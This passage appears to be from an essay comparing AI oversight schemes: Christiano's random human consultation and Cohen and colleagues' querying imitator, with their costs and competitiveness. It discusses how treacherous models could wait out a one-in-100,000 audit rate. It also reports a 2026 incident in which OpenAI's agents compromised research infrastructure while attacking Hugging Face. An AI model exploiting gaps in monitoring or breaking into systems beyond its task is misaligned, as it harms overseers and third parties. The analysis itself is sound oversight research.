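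Code review covers every change, even routine ones, so answering an imitator's queries would take people much less work. But a company that bypasses its reviewers when they slow it down would be tempted to bypass a demonstrator too.

### Consulting the human at random

Christiano has proposed a system that keeps a human in the loop but never waits for her. In the summary of a grant listed as Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), he described it as a middle ground between actual human involvement and no oversight. He wrote that directly controlling each decision becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves.

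Whenever the system needs human feedback on a decision, it flips a heavily biased coin, which in his example comes up heads once in 100,000 flips. It sends the case to the human, with the relevant background, only if the coin comes up heads, and she can reply long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what she would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction. Her replies are used to train the predictor.

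At 10,000 decisions an hour, the human receives one case every ten hours. Even if she spends an hour on each case, at $50 an hour, she costs 0.05 cents per decision, a tenth of what a dedicated person on call costs at the same volume. Nobody has to be on standby, because nothing depends on when she answers. One person could oversee thousands of machines, and a committee could take her place. Christiano saw only two reasons to keep sending people any cases: they need some practice to stay sharp, and the predictor needs data.

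He also worked out how so few answers could correct a cheap but imperfect measure of success, such as money earned. Let R be the cheap measure and A the human's considered rating. The system receives R after every decision, and on a random share ε of decisions it also receives (A − R)/ε. Its average feedback is then

$$R+\varepsilon\cdot\frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}=A$$

as if the human had rated everything. The price is noise, because at one in 100,000 every correction counts 100,000 times. If the two ratings typically differ by 0.1, pinning down the average difference to within about 0.01 takes some 100 consultations, or ten million decisions. At 10,000 decisions an hour, that is six weeks.

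Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that if cases are sent to the human at random, so that the system can't predict which ones, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it learns from and the cases it meets in use. A system that does well on the first must then do well on the second. He expects this guarantee to be stronger than most applications need, and suggests that people use something cheaper where they can.

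The guarantee covers typical performance, but random consultation handles rare disasters poorly. Suppose one decision in a million is dangerous and the predictor gets all of them wrong. The system then takes a harmful action every 100 hours, and the human sees only one in 100,000 of the dangerous decisions. On average, the first would reach her after more than 1,100 years. If a thousand copies shared her answers, it would reach her in a little over a year, but the copies would take about 100,000 harmful actions in that time. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would query her before each dangerous decision, as long as one of its models gave the right prediction and the others disagreed.

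Treacherous models, which behave well until a chosen moment, have a similar advantage. Christiano observed in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that such a model gains nothing by acting when the imitator is likely to detect the disagreement and query the human. If the imitator consults the human at random, she has a one in 100,000 chance of seeing any given decision, and she may see it too late.

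Random consultation has one advantage in ability. The imitator takes actions that the demonstrator would take, whereas Christiano's system can propose any action and use the predicted feedback to judge it. In *Against mimicry*, he writes that a system that simply does what its user would do is more sensible than it first appears but "ultimately seriously flawed". His own system can surpass the human at finding good actions, provided she can recognise them. It also learns from answers she has had hours to consider, so its predictions may come closer to her careful judgement than her own hurried answers would. He suggests testing this by recording the circumstances of real decisions, letting people deliberate at length afterwards, and checking whether a machine or a rushed human comes closer to their conclusions.

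The two methods could work together. The system could query the human before any irreversible action on which its models disagree, and otherwise act on its predictions. It could also send her a random sample of everything it does, to read when she has time. The queries would guard against dangerous errors that only some of the models make. The sample would eventually expose common errors that all the models make, but neither method would catch a rare error that they all make.

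### How much extra cost people will accept

Christiano would like safe AI to cost no more than any other kind, but doubts that this is necessary. He thinks society can coordinate well enough, and has enough other safeguards, to manage if safe AI costs 10 per cent more, or perhaps even twice as much. He still recommends aiming for no extra cost, because he suspects that many designs with a supposedly minor inefficiency will turn out to be completely impractical.

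Whether the imitator meets these limits depends on whether the percentage is measured against the cost of the autonomous system or the cost of doing the task by hand. In the ten-hour example, suppose the autonomous system uses $20 of computing. The imitator uses the same amount, plus $4 for five minutes of the demonstrator's time and $25 for waiting if each minute of delay costs $1. The total is $49, assuming the demonstrator has other work between queries and the extra models cost nothing. Doing the task by hand costs $500 at $50 an hour.

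While customers pay about $500, the additional $29 is 6 per cent of the price, and hardly anyone would object. Once autonomous competitors have driven the price down towards $20, the same $29 makes the imitator cost nearly two and a half times as much as its competitors. A design that is affordable when it is introduced can therefore become unsellable a few years later.

Tolerance for delay should be even lower where AI helps to build the next AI, because delays compound. If one laboratory doubles its capabilities every ten months and another takes 11, then after five years the first has improved 64-fold and the second 44-fold, so a 10 per cent delay in each doubling has produced a gap of nearly 50 per cent. If the second laboratory takes 20 months, it has improved only eightfold, an eighth as much as the first.

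The strongest reason to expect a higher tolerance is that governments can change what the imitator competes with. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict AI agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators more leniently. If the law kept the most dangerous autonomous systems out of a market, the imitator would mainly have to outperform the human working alone, and being 17 times as fast would be more than enough. This would require effective enforcement, in many markets across several countries at once.

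Buyers may also accept a higher price when they bear the consequences of mistakes themselves. A premium of $29 per task pays for itself if it prevents one $29,000 loss in every thousand tasks. Many people would expect it to do so for a payment system or a clinical trial, but few would for restaurant bookings.

### What autonomy has cost

Autonomous systems also face delays, and some in 2026 were substantial. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in connection with an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions.

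A careful researcher would not have broken into another company's computers to finish a task, so a faithful imitator of one would not have either. The design is meant to prevent this kind of event.

But the disruption to the developer was modest. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power assigned to Astra fell by 59 per cent, but a 17 per cent increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. By these figures, total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by about 2 per cent. A company that had only one model and lost two weeks a year would lose 4 per cent of its working time. Avoiding delays on this scale would justify an overhead of a few per cent, but not a system that takes three and a half times as long. Such incidents do more harm to the people whose systems the agents attack than to the developer.

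### Where the imitator has its best and worst chances

The imitator is most promising in work where the demonstrator's judgement is the product. If a client values a particular travel agent's taste, no system can offer better taste, because nobody has a measure by which it would be better. The same is true of a sales representative who manages long relationships by email, or an editor with a distinctive style. Half an hour's delay does little harm in these jobs, and a blunder that loses a client can cost far more than the demonstrator's time.

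It could also suit high-stakes decisions that are hard to undo, such as approving large loans or changing a patient's long-term medication. Organisations that make these decisions already employ experts and expect to wait for them, so a query adds little to their costs. An action that no competent expert would take, on the other hand, could be ruinous. But there must be enough cases for the imitator to learn from, and they must be similar enough that it does not query the expert about most of them.

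The design is least likely to compete where each step depends on the last and seconds matter. A vehicle in traffic or a program trading on a stock exchange can't stop for five minutes to wait for a human, and after even one minute the right answer may have changed. Driverless taxis can use human advice because they keep driving by themselves while they wait, but the imitator can't act on its own in the meantime without giving up its guarantee.

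The design also does badly where success is easy to measure and machines can surpass people. An operator who schedules deliveries wants the shortest routes, not the routes an experienced dispatcher would have chosen. If a faster and better system can also test its answers before anyone acts on them, the operator has little reason to pay for a human's caution. The design is also a poor fit for decisions worth very little, because even a rare query to a human can cost more than the decision is worth, as Facebook's experience with M suggests.

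In software development, autonomous systems have the advantage when an agent writes code on a separate copy of a program, with good tests and an easy way to reverse each change. Companies that skip human review of this work probably lose little on most changes. But if an agent could delete a live database, a five-minute wait for somebody who knows the system is worthwhile, because tests can't restore the data.
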